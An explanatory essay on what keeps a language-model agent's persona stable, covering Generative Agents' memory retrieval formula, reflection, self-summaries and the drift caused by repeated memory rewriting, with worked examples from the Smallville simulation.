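# External memory, reflection and planning as sources of a stable persona in language-model agents

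## What it means for an agent's persona to persist, and what could make it do so

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model to hold conversations or carry out tasks. Many agents have a persona, a named or described character that the developer wants the agent to speak and act as, such as a tutor, a companion or a shopkeeper in a game. A persona persists if this character stays recognisably the same over time, across sessions and situations. Persona drift is a measurable move away from the character the agent started with.

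Persistence needs an explanation because the language model itself retains nothing from its conversations. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while people use it. Natangelo (2025) points out in *The Narrative Continuity Test* that no information carries over from one call to the next, so the program has to send the earlier conversation again every time. Without that text, a model that has just produced an hour of dialogue for a shy librarian has no record of the character on the next call.

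A character can persist even if the model keeps nothing between conversations. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a small simulated town of twenty-five agents. One of them, John Lin, began as a single paragraph describing a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people and lives with his wife, Mei, a college professor, and their son, Eddy, who studies music theory. One morning Eddy tells John about a composition due that week. A little later Mei asks whether Eddy has left for school, and John mentions the composition. He can do so because the scaffold saved a record of the talk with Eddy, retrieved it when Mei spoke, and included it in the model's input. The scaffold, which some developers call a harness, is the software around the model that stores text, chooses what the model sees and carries out its actions. The model and the scaffold together make up the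 agent, and John is its persona.

The scaffold has to choose what to include because a model can take in only a limited amount of text per call, its context window, and the record of a long enough life will overflow any window. Park and colleagues add that the full record can distract the model. A larger window does not remove this problem. The position of the text also matters. Most current models accept a system prompt, privileged instructions that come before the conversation and that the model is trained to weigh more heavily. Somebody building John Lin today would probably put his paragraph in the system prompt.

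In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. The program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Two agents on the same model share the function P. Apart from chance and the sampling settings, John Lin can therefore differ from Isabella Rodriguez, who works in the town's café, only through w₁ … wₙ, the text the scaffold supplies.

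So the two agents differ only in their text, but what is stable about each may also come from the model they share. John might be kind every day because his paragraph describes a kind man, or because the model would seem kind with almost any paragraph. The accounts below disagree about whether this stability comes from the text or the model.

### Three accounts of where the character comes from

Park and colleagues hold that an architecture builds a persistent persona. They accept that the model has absorbed a wide range of human behaviour from its training text and can already produce believable behaviour for a single moment within a narrow context, but it has no past to act on. Their architecture stores what the agent observes, retrieves what is relevant to the present, and has the model draw general conclusions from the stored records and write plans. The conclusions and plans go back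 into the same store, so a conclusion about John on Tuesday can be part of the model's input on Wednesday. The opening paragraph is only a starting point for the persona. Without these mechanisms, Park and colleagues expect that the model will still produce behaviour, but the agent may not react to its own past, may miss important inferences and may not stay coherent over the long term.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, reach a similar view from philosophy. They define an agent as a system whose actions and goals always depend on its external environment, its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can interact with that environment) and its accessible history (what this individual system has learned and achieved over time). They conclude that language models are not yet agents by this definition, and suggest that combining the architecture of Park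 and colleagues with modules from another system, Coscientist, could be a way to build one. They are writing about agency rather than personality, but if they are right, an agent that loses its accessible history loses both facts about its past and any link between its conduct and its own experience.

Shanahan and colleagues (*Nature*, November 2023) would describe John Lin as a role. A developer turns a model into a conversational agent by placing a dialogue prompt before the user's words. This prompt contains a description of a character, some sample dialogue and a cue. The most likely continuation is what someone fitting that description would say next, so the model plays that role. The conversation then becomes part of the prompt. As it grows, it extends or overwrites the short description, and a user can unintentionally lead the agent into a quite different role.

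Shanahan and colleagues add that the model never settles on one fully specified character. Suppose a person plays twenty questions with a chatbot that claims to have thought of an object but hasn't. Each answer only has to fit the earlier ones, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, a different object may appear that fits just as well. The same applies to any detail that John Lin's text leaves out. If asked what he ate as a boy, the model will give a plausible answer, and perhaps a different one on another run. An easy remedy, which Shanahan and colleagues mention in a footnote, is to let the agent record a specific object in a hidden monologue. An external memory does much the same for a character's whole life, because it fixes improvised details by recording them and showing them to the model again.

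On the role-play account, removing John's stored experiences should leave his persona in place as long as the description remains. He would lose his particular details and invent new ones. He might even stay closer to the original description, because no accumulated conversation would overwrite it. If the description were removed too, the persona would be lost. However, Shanahan and colleagues discuss base models, which have learned only to predict text, and they say it is unclear how further training affects their account. Nearly every agent now in use runs on a model that has had such training.

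In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) discuss the default persona, the character a model presents when nobody has assigned another. They hold that a model learns many characters in pre-training, when it only predicts text. Post-training, in which developers reward some responses and discourage others, then refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. In their Bayesian account, pre-training leaves many hypotheses about the Assistant open (is it helpful, rude, manipulative?), and each training example, an input x with a response y, adds weight to the hypotheses on which the Assistant would answer x with y. Training can also attach behaviour to a name, so a name may be all the text that separates two agents. Marks and colleagues cite work in which a model was trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, and then responded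 in German when told to respond as Pangolin.

In the formal statement of the persona selection model, training leaves a distribution over Assistant personas rather than a single one, and whatever the model reads at run time narrows that distribution further. Marks and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent character in every context, or that models always stay in character. They make no prediction about John Lin, but one follows fairly directly from their view. If his memories were removed, his temperament should survive to the extent that it resembles the Assistant's, and a helpful shopkeeper's temperament resembles it closely. If the descriptions of John and Isabella were removed along with their memories, both agents should fall back on the same Assistant.

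The accounts can all be partly right, and Marks and colleagues list Shanahan and colleagues among their predecessors. Their predictions differ most clearly for a persona unlike the Assistant, such as a rude or secretive one. If the persona depends on the prompt, a good description should keep it stable, whereas if training pulls the model towards its default, the agent should become more like the Assistant whenever the persona text in its context is sparse or old.

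### Four things that can persist

"Recognisably the same" covers several properties, and an agent can keep one while losing another.

Knowledge of one's own past is the easiest part of a persona to check, because John either reports Eddy's composition correctly or he doesn't. Manner of speaking covers vocabulary, formality, length and tone. John's opening paragraph doesn't describe how he talks, so his manner must come from the model or from earlier dialogue that the scaffold puts back into the prompt. Traits and choices include his readiness to help, the candidate he would vote for and how he spends a free afternoon. First-person identity is who the agent speaks as when it says "I".

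First-person identity and knowledge of the past are distinct, though easy to confuse. A program could load John Lin's complete record and ask the model questions about him, and the model might answer them all correctly while still speaking as an AI assistant describing a shopkeeper. An agent can also claim to be John while making up his entire life.

It is also unclear what "I" refers to when a language-model agent uses it. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on how AI systems model themselves, lists six candidates: the weights, the character, a single conversation, the scaffolded system with its tools and memory, a lineage of successive models, and all the running copies of a model. It adds that many systems simply follow cues from the user and the context. The choice matters for an agent with stored memories, because if it speaks as a single conversation it ends with that conversation, but if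 it speaks as the scaffolded system its past includes earlier conversations. Philosophers also disagree about whether there is a character to persist at all. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends realism about characters against the view that they are illusions, and stays neutral on whether they are conscious. Researchers can measure whether behaviour stays the same without settling that dispute.

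Natangelo's Narrative Continuity Test divides the subject differently, into five axes. Situated memory overlaps with knowledge of one's own past, but also requires the system to recognise which facts matter, place them in time and bring them up unasked. If a user mentions a food allergy in the first session, the system should take it into account when discussing meals in the fifth. Goal persistence falls under traits and choices. Stylistic and semantic stability covers both manner of speaking and the positions the agent takes, which are closer to traits. Persona and role continuity comes closest to first-person identity, though it also requires the agent to stay within the limits of its role, so that a medical explainer does not start prescribing. The remaining axis, autonomous self-correction, covers whether the system notices its own mistakes and keeps to the correction afterwards, and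 has no counterpart among the four aspects.

Natangelo's test is a conceptual proposal. He offers no protocol or thresholds, and presents his cases from deployed products as illustrations. He insists that continuity exists only when all five axes hold together, and calls anything less "fragmented competence". That may be a fair standard for deciding whether a system deserves trust as a lasting partner, but it is a poor one for finding causes. Removing one component may damage John's knowledge of last week without affecting his politeness, and a single verdict on the whole would hide that difference.

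He also regards notes that software stores and replays into the prompt as retrieval without retention, and argues that no stateless model, however large, can meet the five criteria. But the criteria describe behaviour. If a scaffold reliably brings up the allergy at the right moment in the fifth session, it is hard to see which part of the memory criterion it has failed. Whether scaffolds can do this is an empirical question.

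### Four ways of testing the accounts

The simplest experiment is an ablation, which removes a component to see what changes. Park and colleagues limited their agents' access to memory, reflection and planning, and then interviewed them. If John's character survives without his memories, either it did not depend on them or something else could take their place. If it collapses, the memories were necessary in that set-up. But deleting text also shortens the prompt, which may alter the model's output for reasons unrelated to John, so a careful experimenter would replace the deleted text with neutral text of similar length. John's memory also contains more than his experiences. Park and colleagues entered his opening paragraph into it phrase by phrase, so emptying it would delete the description of who he is along with the record of what has happened to him.

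Corrupting a component means changing its contents without removing it. In John's description, he thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. Suppose somebody adds a false record of a bitter quarrel between them to John's memory. If John then turns cold towards Sam, the content of the memory is affecting his behaviour, which removing the memory would show less directly. If he stays friendly, the description or the model's training has outweighed the false record. Corruption also matters outside the laboratory, because errors and attackers can alter a memory that software can write to.

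A transplant gives one agent the persona text or memories of another. It tests whether a component is sufficient, whereas removal tests whether it is necessary. Transplanting all of the text is uninformative because the notation above already implies the result. If the agent that has been Isabella receives John's entire text, on the same model and with the same input, it is John, apart from chance. A partial transplant, such as combining John's description with Isabella's memories, creates a conflict that can show which component governs each aspect of the persona. For example, the agent might call itself John but remember serving coffee.

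The last experiment keeps all the text and changes the underlying model, as some ordinary products do when they pass a conversation from a standard model to a reasoning model. Philosophers disagree about what survives. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, identifies the thing we talk to with a thread of conversational memory, which can continue through the change as long as the new model takes over the context. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues against him that the individual lasts only for a single model's part in the conversation, even if the user notices no break. As a rough rule, behaviour that changes with the model came at least partly from the model, and behaviour that stays the same probably came from the text. The second inference is weaker because models from different companies learn from overlapping material, including one another's output. *The Artificial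 Self* notes that later systems have tended to claim, wrongly, that they are ChatGPT. If John stays patient and courteous after the change, both models may already have had a patient and courteous Assistant.

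## Recording and retrieving an agent's experience

John Lin told Mei about Eddy's composition in Smallville, a game world that Park and colleagues built with houses, a café, a bar, a park, a college and a few shops. They ran all twenty-five agents on gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT from early 2023. Current models are far stronger, so some of the agents' mistakes may now be rare. The memory design has aged better. According to Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026), in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, most retrieval-based memory systems still use its scoring formula.

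### The memory stream

The scaffold splits John's opening paragraph at the semicolons, so he begins with ten separate memories. One describes his job and his love of helping people, another his affection for his family, and another his opinion of Sam Moore.

At each step of the game, a server sends every agent a description of the people and objects within its visual range. The scaffold adds these observations to the agent's memory stream, a time-stamped list in plain language, along with the agent's own actions, reflections and plans. Isabella's stream might record that she is setting out pastries, that Maria Lopez is studying for a chemistry test over coffee, that the refrigerator is empty, and that there was a conversation about a Valentine's Day party.

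A record holds a sentence, its creation time and the time when the scaffold last retrieved it, and it receives an importance score at creation. Nothing in this format marks a record as part of the agent's identity, so a prompt may include the sentence about the empty refrigerator and leave out the one about John's love for his family. Many of the prompts also include a short summary of the agent's goals and disposition, but the scaffold generates that summary as it runs, and Park and colleagues expect it to change as the stream fills with experience.

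### How the scaffold chooses a memory

Retrieval starts with a query that describes the present situation or poses a question about it. For example, when John sees Eddy walking in the garden, the scaffold searches for memories about John's relationship with Eddy and about what Eddy is doing. The retrieved memories include that Eddy is John's son, is writing a composition, and likes to walk when he is thinking about music. With these memories in the prompt, the model has John ask how the composition is going.

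To rank the memories, the scaffold gives each one three scores.

To separate ordinary events from significant ones, the scaffold asks the underlying model to rate the importance of each new memory from 1 (mundane, like brushing one's teeth) to 10 (poignant, like a break-up or a college acceptance). The model gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. The prompt, as printed by Park and colleagues, contains the scale and the memory but no description of the agent. The ratings therefore reflect how important an event is to people in general, according to the model, and an agent who cares about tidiness would get the same 2 for cleaning a room as any other agent. So the model's training already influences John's character at this stage, by affecting which of his memories are retrieved later.

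A memory's recency score is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the scaffold last retrieved the memory. The score falls by 0.5% each hour and halves after nearly six game days.

Relevance measures how close a memory is in meaning to the query. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers treated as a vector, and texts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. Relevance is the cosine of the angle between the memory's embedding m and the query's embedding q, (m · q) / (|m| |q|). When the query concerns a chemistry test, a memory about the chemistry teacher scores much higher than one about breakfast.

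The three scores have different ranges, so the scaffold rescales each of them to run from 0 to 1. It subtracts the lowest value among the memories and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. Then it adds them up:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The scaffold puts the highest-scoring memories into the prompt, as many as fit.

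Suppose Smallville had run for longer than its two days, and somebody asks John what matters to him at the moment. He has only three memories, to keep the arithmetic short. The recency values use Park and colleagues' decay factor, but the memories, importance ratings and cosine similarities are invented. Each of the three middle columns gives the rescaled value first and the original in brackets.

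| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John is restocking the pharmacy shelves | 1 | 1.00 (0.995) | 0.00 (2) | 0.00 (0.72) | 1.00 |
| John and Tom are discussing Sam Moore's campaign for mayor | 24 | 0.64 (0.887) | 0.50 (5) | 0.60 (0.78) | 1.74 |
| A customer is thanking John for getting her medicine in time | 72 | 0.00 (0.697) | 1.00 (8) | 1.00 (0.82) | 2.00 |

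If only one memory fits, the prompt will include the one about the grateful customer, and John will probably say that he cares about helping people get their medicine. If the developer doubles the weight on recency, the scores become 2.00, 2.37 and 2.00, so the conversation with Tom ranks first and John comes across as preoccupied with local politics. His past, his description and the underlying model are the same in both cases.

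Rescaling makes recency matter more than the slow decay suggests. The oldest memory keeps 70 per cent of its original recency, but its rescaled score is 0 because it is the lowest of the three. When an agent has only a short history, the difference in recency between this morning and the day before yesterday can count for as much as the difference in importance between brushing one's teeth and a break-up.

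Retrieving a memory also makes it more likely to be retrieved again, because the scaffold measures recency from when it last used the memory, not from the event. If someone asks John the same question an hour later, with nothing new in his stream, the customer's thanks are now the most recently used memory. Their score rises from 2.00 to the maximum of 3.00, while the political conversation's score falls to 1.10. Park and colleagues do not discuss this as a source of stable character, but it follows from their formula, and it could make an agent's account of itself become more stable even if the first choice between memories was close.

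The choice of memories affects how an agent describes itself. Park and colleagues considered how Isabella would answer if asked what she was passionate about. When they condensed all her experiences to fit the context window, the reply was vague, mentioning collaborating on events and keeping the café clean and organised. When the scaffold retrieved selected memories instead, she spoke of making people feel welcome and planning events such as the Valentine's Day party. The second answer sounds more like a particular person, but it isn't necessarily a more accurate summary of her two days, much of which she may well have spent cleaning and organising.

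### When retrieval goes wrong

Rajiv Patel, a painter, had heard that Sam Moore was running for mayor. When an interviewer asked him about the election, he replied, "I haven't been following the election too closely." His memory stream contained the relevant record, but the scaffold had not given it to the model. The reply sounds natural for a busy artist, and a listener would assume he had little interest in politics. A retrieval failure can therefore look like a trait, so anyone who judges an agent's character from its answers also needs to check its memory stream.

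Tom Moreno said he wasn't sure there was a Valentine's Day party, but that if there was one, he had to discuss the election with Isabella there. The scaffold had retrieved the record of his agreement with Isabella but not the record in which he heard about the party. A person who remembers agreeing to talk at a party can usually work out that there is a party. But the formula scores each record separately and has no rule for retrieving a memory because another depends on it.

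In other cases the model added to what the scaffold gave it. Isabella knew about Sam's candidacy and said so, but she also said that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko Yamamoto described her neighbour, Adam Smith, as an economist who had written *The Wealth of Nations*. The model had learned about the eighteenth-century economist in training, and the shared name was enough for it to attribute his book to the neighbour. Better retrieval would not necessarily prevent this, because an accurate memory of the neighbour would still include his name.

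The agents rarely invented memories outright. Park and colleagues asked them whether they knew one another and checked the answers against the memory streams. Of 453 answers, six were false claims. An agent that lacked a memory usually admitted it. An agent that admits gaps in its memory of its past is easier to correct than one that invents memories to fill them.

Retrieval also gets harder the longer an agent runs. As the agents learned about more places, some began to choose odd ones. Many had lunch at the café at first, but a few who found out about a nearby bar started going there at midday. Park and colleagues had meant the bar as a place to meet later in the day. The new habit looked like a change of character, but the only change was that the agents had more options in memory.

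### Temperament in the retrieval weights

The example with John shows that a developer can change his character without editing his description. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, turns this into an exercise. Its version of Smallville is a café with three agents. Dolores and Maeve are baristas with the same personality, and Bernard, their moody and sometimes confrontational manager, is there to upset them. Maeve has Park and colleagues' memory system, while Dolores has one that favours bad experiences.

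The textbook describes this bias in two ways that are not quite equivalent. In the text, negative memories receive higher importance scores when the scaffold saves them. The formula instead leaves importance unchanged and adds a fourth term for emotional valence, which measures how strongly good or bad the event was on a scale from 0 to 1. The scaffold multiplies this term by 1.5 if the event was bad. Suppose Bernard insults Dolores and a customer compliments her, and the two memories tie at 2.0 on the original three terms. If both have a valence of 0.8, the compliment scores 2.8 and the insult 3.2. Maeve's scaffold would rank the two memories equally, whereas Dolores's would retrieve the insult first. The difference between the descriptions matters because Smallville agents reflect when enough important events have accumulated. Raising importance would make Dolores reflect more often when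 she has a bad day, but the separate term would only change what she retrieves.

Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the bias measurably changes behaviour over time and that a persona description does not reliably keep it stable. The chapter gives no figures for the change, so the exercise is better evidence of how a bias could work than of how strong it is. Two agents with the same description will also come to behave differently by chance, especially if Bernard happens to pick on one of them. A convincing experiment would need many runs, some with the biased memory given to Maeve. The textbook asks students to question the measure, since a language model rates how positive or negative the agents' behaviour is.

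The psychological basis for the bias is also open to dispute. Van Duijn and colleagues rely on the finding that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones. *In Human Memory, Good Can Be Stronger Than Bad*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, argues that memory is an exception because people often remember positive material better and the feelings prompted by happy memories last longer. It attributes this to people's desire to protect and improve their view of themselves. A developer who took this view would apply the factor of 1.5 to good events instead, and Dolores would become the barista who remembers compliments. Developers could defend either choice as an imitation of human memory, but each would give her a different temperament.

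*Sentipolis* (2026) stores emotion more directly. Its scaffold gives each agent a persistent emotional state, with a fast-changing and a slow-changing part, and attaches emotions to memories. This is meant to prevent what the paper calls emotional amnesia, in which an agent's feelings from one encounter do not carry over to the next. The paper reports that its agents formed mutual relationships and a stable community, which it did not find with Park and colleagues' design. The comparison cannot show how much the emotional tags on memories contributed, because the two designs differ in several components. It does suggest that agents may need more than a record of events to behave as if those events had mattered to them.

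### Later memory designs

In Smallville, a fixed formula determines what the model sees. In MemGPT, another system from 2023, the model controls much of this itself. Sheverev and colleagues compare MemGPT to a computer's operating system, which moves data between a small, fast memory and a large, slow one. The prompt contains the instructions, a block of notes that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. When the queue grows too long, the scaffold summarises the oldest part. Everything else is kept in external stores, which the model can search or add to by issuing commands. The scaffold warns the model when the prompt is nearly full. Sheverev and colleagues see the same principle in the memory files that coding agents now keep for themselves.

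The change means that the model's own habits affect the persona's memory at two points. A model that tends to note down facts about the user but not its own opinions would leave its persona with little record of itself, whereas Smallville's scaffold saves both automatically.

Other designs focus on keeping facts up to date. Mem0 extracts facts and preferences from conversations and revises them when a new one conflicts with an old one. Graphiti records when each fact started and stopped being true, so an agent like John could change jobs and still know where he used to work. With Smallville's list, the model has to infer from the sentences which job is current and which is past.

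Sheverev and colleagues argue that even a context window of a million tokens does not replace selective memory, because reading a whole history on every call is slow and expensive, and models tend to lose track of material in the middle. In their experiments on questions about scientific papers, Graphiti came first on one of the two test sets while returning up to 2.6 million characters per question. When every system was limited to about 30,000 characters, Graphiti fell to the bottom of the ranking. An agent may therefore seem more like itself under a new memory design only because the design gives it more text.

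### Repetition and character

Much of what an agent retrieves is a record of its own behaviour. In *Mini-Psych-Agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined how this record affects an agent's choices. They turned 25 psychological experiments into interactive tasks and ran agents on three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash. Some agents had no memory, some saw their full history in the task, and others saw a selection or summary of it. For comparison, they also trained a small neural network on human choices in each task and ran it on the same tasks.

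In one task, the player chooses a door and then makes a second choice that depends on it. The neural network that imitated people repeated its previous door 49 per cent of the time. Agents without memory repeated theirs 36 to 48 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and agents that saw the full history did so 67 to 96 per cent of the time. Agents that saw only the six most relevant records, the setup closest to Smallville's, fell in between, at 46 to 80 per cent.

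Repeating a choice can be a good strategy. In the Iowa gambling task, where some decks of cards pay better in the long run, agents with a full history chose the better decks 70 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the imitation of people. They also switched decks much less often, which makes sense once a player has found a good deck. Across the tasks that have a correct answer, memory improved the agents' performance on average.

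That explanation fails when the goal changes. In the door task, Cao and colleagues looked at what players did when the goal was reversed after a rewarded round. Human participants chose the same door again 25 per cent of the time, while agents on GPT and DeepSeek did so 81 to 99 per cent of the time with most kinds of memory. The agents no longer had a reason to return to the door, but their earlier choice was still recorded in the prompt. The model may simply have continued the pattern in the prompt, although Cao and colleagues did not test why the agents persisted.

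It is less clear whether such repetition counts as character. These agents had no persona and started every run with empty memories, so the experiment concerns choices in a game, not the personality of an agent like John. An agent that always takes the left-hand door has a persistent trait, if that only means staying recognisably the same. People also keep some habits after the reasons for them are gone, and we count some of those as part of who they are. But we also expect character to explain what a person does in new circumstances. A generous man who learns that his gifts are doing harm will look for another way to help. If he keeps giving the same gifts, we will start to doubt that he ever gave them out of generosity.

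A record can also preserve an accidental choice, just as it preserves an improvised detail of John's childhood. Suppose ten copies of John start with the same description and no record of any political opinions, and somebody asks each of them whom he will vote for. If all ten choose Sam Moore, the preference probably comes from the description, which calls Sam a kind man, or from the model. If five choose Sam and five choose his opponent, the first answer was close to random, but a copy whose memory leads it to repeat that answer for the rest of its run will appear to have settled convictions.

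## Reflection as a way of writing a self-description

If a copy of John keeps choosing Sam Moore, its memory records each choice but not what kind of voter he is. Most of what the scaffold saves is plain observation, such as "John is restocking the pharmacy shelves", and retrieval can only return what was saved. Park and colleagues wanted their agents to draw conclusions from these records, so they added reflections, which are general statements that the model writes from stored memories and the scaffold saves as new memories. Many reflections are about other people, but those about the agent itself gradually form a self-description that no developer wrote.

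### From a hundred records to a conclusion

Klaus Mueller is a twenty-year-old sociology student in Smallville who is writing a paper on gentrification. The scaffold adds up the importance ratings of the events he has recently perceived and starts a reflection when the total passes 150. Passing 150 would take 76 events rated 2, such as cleaning a room, but only 19 rated 8, such as asking a crush out on a date. In practice, the agents reflected two or three times a game day.

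The scaffold first sends the model Klaus's 100 latest records. These might show that he is reading a book on gentrification, that he is talking to a librarian about his project, and that a library desk is free. The model then proposes the three most salient high-level questions the records can answer, such as what topic Klaus is passionate about or what his relationship with Maria Lopez is.

The scaffold then runs the usual retrieval with each question as the query, which can return records older than the latest 100 as well as earlier reflections. It numbers the retrieved statements and asks the model for five high-level insights, each with the numbers of the statements that support it. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification "(because of 1, 2, 8, 15)". The scaffold saves this insight in the memory stream with pointers to those records.

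*The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (Feng, Feng and Qin, 2023) treats this whole process as summarising, in which the questions condense 100 records into three topics and the insights resemble a literature review that cites its sources. This describes the mechanics well, but a summary should contain only what was in the original, and an observation that Klaus is reading contains nothing about dedication. He might be reading because a deadline is close. The model infers the trait from his actions, and because the prompt asks for five insights, the model will probably produce five even when the records support only two.

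The prompt also presents the records in the third person, as "Statements about Klaus Mueller", so the model writes about him as a biographer would. It later draws on this description when it speaks as Klaus in the first person.

Because the scaffold saves reflections as memories, new reflections can build on old ones. One of the numbered statements in the example was that Klaus enjoys reading a book on gentrification. This was already a reflection, since an observation would only have recorded that he was reading one. Park and colleagues draw the result as a tree, with observations as the leaves and more abstract statements further up, ending in the conclusion that Klaus is highly dedicated to his research. Each step from "is reading" to "enjoys reading" to "is dedicated" goes a little beyond its evidence.

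A tree like this can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose two reflections, that Klaus enjoys reading about cities and that he spends his free time studying, are both based on the same three library visits. A third reflection that cites them both would seem to have two independent sources of support. A developer could find the overlap by following the pointers, but the published procedure does not have the scaffold check for it.

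### What Klaus and Maria worked out

Klaus was asked to choose one person he knows to spend an hour with. With only his observations to go on, he picked Wolfgang Schulz, who lives near him in the college dorm and so appears in more of his records than anyone else, though the two only ever see each other in passing. With reflections, Klaus had concluded that he was passionate about research and that Maria also worked hard on hers, in a different field, and he chose her instead.

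Maria was asked what she might give Wolfgang for his birthday. Without access to her reflections, she said she didn't know what he liked, although they had talked many times. With them, she answered that he was interested in mathematical music composition, and suggested books on composition or special software.

Maria's observations were available in both conditions of the interview. The model failed to draw the conclusion from them when asked, but it could use one that an earlier call had drawn. So the examples are good evidence that reflection helps an agent make inferences from its experience.

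They are much weaker evidence of a stable character. Maria's answer is about Wolfgang's tastes, and a Maria with quite different traits could have given it. Klaus's choice expresses his own preference, but he made it only once. In a sample interview that Park and colleagues print, the interviewer asks Klaus which of the people he has recently talked to he would like to spend time with, and he names Ayesha Khan because they had discussed their research projects. The question is worded differently, so this doesn't contradict his choice of Maria, and his reason is almost the same. If anything about Klaus persists across the two answers, it is a liking for people who do research, which could come from his opening description as easily as from his reflections.

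When the interviewer in the same interview asks Klaus what inspires him most, he mentions local politics, medication development and mathematical patterns in nature. These sound more like the interests of Sam Moore, John Lin and Wolfgang than those of a sociology student. Reflections draw on everything an agent has seen and heard, so they may present other people's interests as the agent's own.

### The summary that goes into other prompts

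A reflection can affect behaviour whenever retrieval selects it, and it can have a more regular influence through what Park and colleagues call the agent's summary description. The scaffold writes Eddy Lin's by retrieving memories for the query "Eddy Lin's core characteristics" and prompting the model to describe him based on those statements. The model answers that he studies music theory and composition, loves to explore different musical styles and is always looking to expand his knowledge. The scaffold does the same for his current daily occupation and his feeling about his recent progress in life. It then combines the three answers with his name, age and a few innate traits (friendly, outgoing, hospitable).

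The scaffold stores this paragraph and updates it at regular intervals, because many prompts include it. The model reads it when it plans Eddy's day, decides whether he should react to something, writes his side of a conversation and chooses where he goes.

The self-description can therefore produce its own evidence. Once Klaus's summary describes him as dedicated to his research, the model is likely to plan an afternoon in the library for him. The scaffold records him working there, which gives the model more evidence for calling him dedicated in the next reflection. That reflection is also closer in meaning to "core characteristics" than any single observation of him reading, so the scaffold will tend to retrieve it over those observations when it next updates the summary.

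This would work just as well for a mistaken conclusion. Suppose Klaus spends a busy week alone and the model concludes that he prefers his own company. The model adds this to his summary, his plans leave out lunch with friends, and after another week his records support the conclusion, which was false at first but has become true. Klaus would seem very consistent to anybody who met him then, although he would have drifted from the character his developer described. His innate traits might limit this drift, since they do not come from the three queries, but nobody has tested this in Smallville. The simulation lasted two days, long enough for perhaps four to six reflections per agent.

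### Losing detail through repeated summarising

Smallville keeps its observations and stores each reflection alongside the records it came from. The scaffold writes each new summary from retrieved memories, so an error in one summary doesn't necessarily carry over into the next. Many later systems instead save space by replacing old memories with a shorter version, which they later shorten again.

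Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who likes mild spicy food. One rewrite records that the user likes spicy food and a later one that the user loves very spicy food, until the agent recommends ghost pepper wings. Each version is a fairly natural paraphrase of the one before it. They call this semantic drift and define it as

δ(M, K) = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

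Here M is the memory after some number of updates and K is the content it ought to represent. E turns each into an embedding, and sim is cosine similarity, which is also used to measure relevance in retrieval. Drift is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Nobody has direct access to K, so Lam and colleagues suggest using in its place a log of raw observations that the system may add to but never edit.

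They then argue that the system can limit drift. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, then T rewrites add at most T × ε. If the system corrects its memory against the raw log after every N rewrites, the error stays around N × ε, plus any error the correction leaves behind, however long the agent runs. With ε at 0.01, fifty rewrites could produce a drift of 0.5, but only about 0.1 if the system corrects its memory every ten rewrites.

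Adding the errors can understate drift, because cosine distances are not additive. Suppose every rewrite turns the embedding by 10 degrees in the same direction. The distance between one version and the next is about 0.015, and five of these distances sum to 0.076. But after five rewrites the embedding has turned by 50 degrees, and its distance from the original is 0.36. So if the error of a rewrite means its distance from the previous version, drift can grow much faster than the formula allows. Returning to the raw log would still help, perhaps more than Lam and colleagues claim.

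The measure may also miss the changes that matter most for a persona. "John loves his family" and "John resents his family" differ by only one word, so their embeddings could be close. A rewrite that reversed John's feelings might then score as less drift than one that left out half his neighbours.

Lam and colleagues model the effect but run no experiment, leaving others to test whether drift grows in proportion to the number of updates. They also cite Smallville as a case of repeated summarising, which fits its higher-level reflections but overlooks the original observations, which remain in memory.

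Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the damage in task-solving agents in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They took 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory, gave the model their correct solutions and had it write down general lessons, revising them after each puzzle. After ten rounds it solved only 52.6 per cent of the puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions in one go, it still solved them all. Both conditions used the same solutions, so the repeated rewriting must have done the harm. Agents that could choose whether to summarise mostly kept their raw records, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise.

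One cause that Zhang and colleagues identify is that rewriting removed the conditions under which a lesson held, and the model then applied the lesson too widely. The same could happen to a persona. If John is short with a customer who has been shouting at him, a summary may record only that he is short with customers. His reaction to one situation has then become a trait, and nothing left in the summary could correct it.

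The loss is not always so severe. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) describes a memory system that stores facts from long conversations as a network and reorganises them in repeated cycles. After twenty cycles, about ten times as many as the system would normally run, its retention of rare facts had fallen by roughly 12 to 13 per cent. The rate of unsupported content in the entries it had composed itself was still high, but had not risen, at 27 per cent at the start and 25 per cent at the end.

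Single events tend to disappear from memory. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows an agent doing household tasks in a simulated home. A method for using a desk lamp stayed in memory because later episodes supported it. The record of an ordinary errand with a remote control at first included the destination, then shrank to one item in a list of completed tasks, and finally kept no details. This is one traced run, but the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) warns of the same problem, which it calls "information smoothing". Dropping such details is sensible for household chores, but a character may be shaped more by one betrayal or one kindness than by many ordinary days. A memory that keeps only what recurs will lose such events, and so will preserve John's habits better than his reasons for them.

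### Does reflection change an agent's traits?

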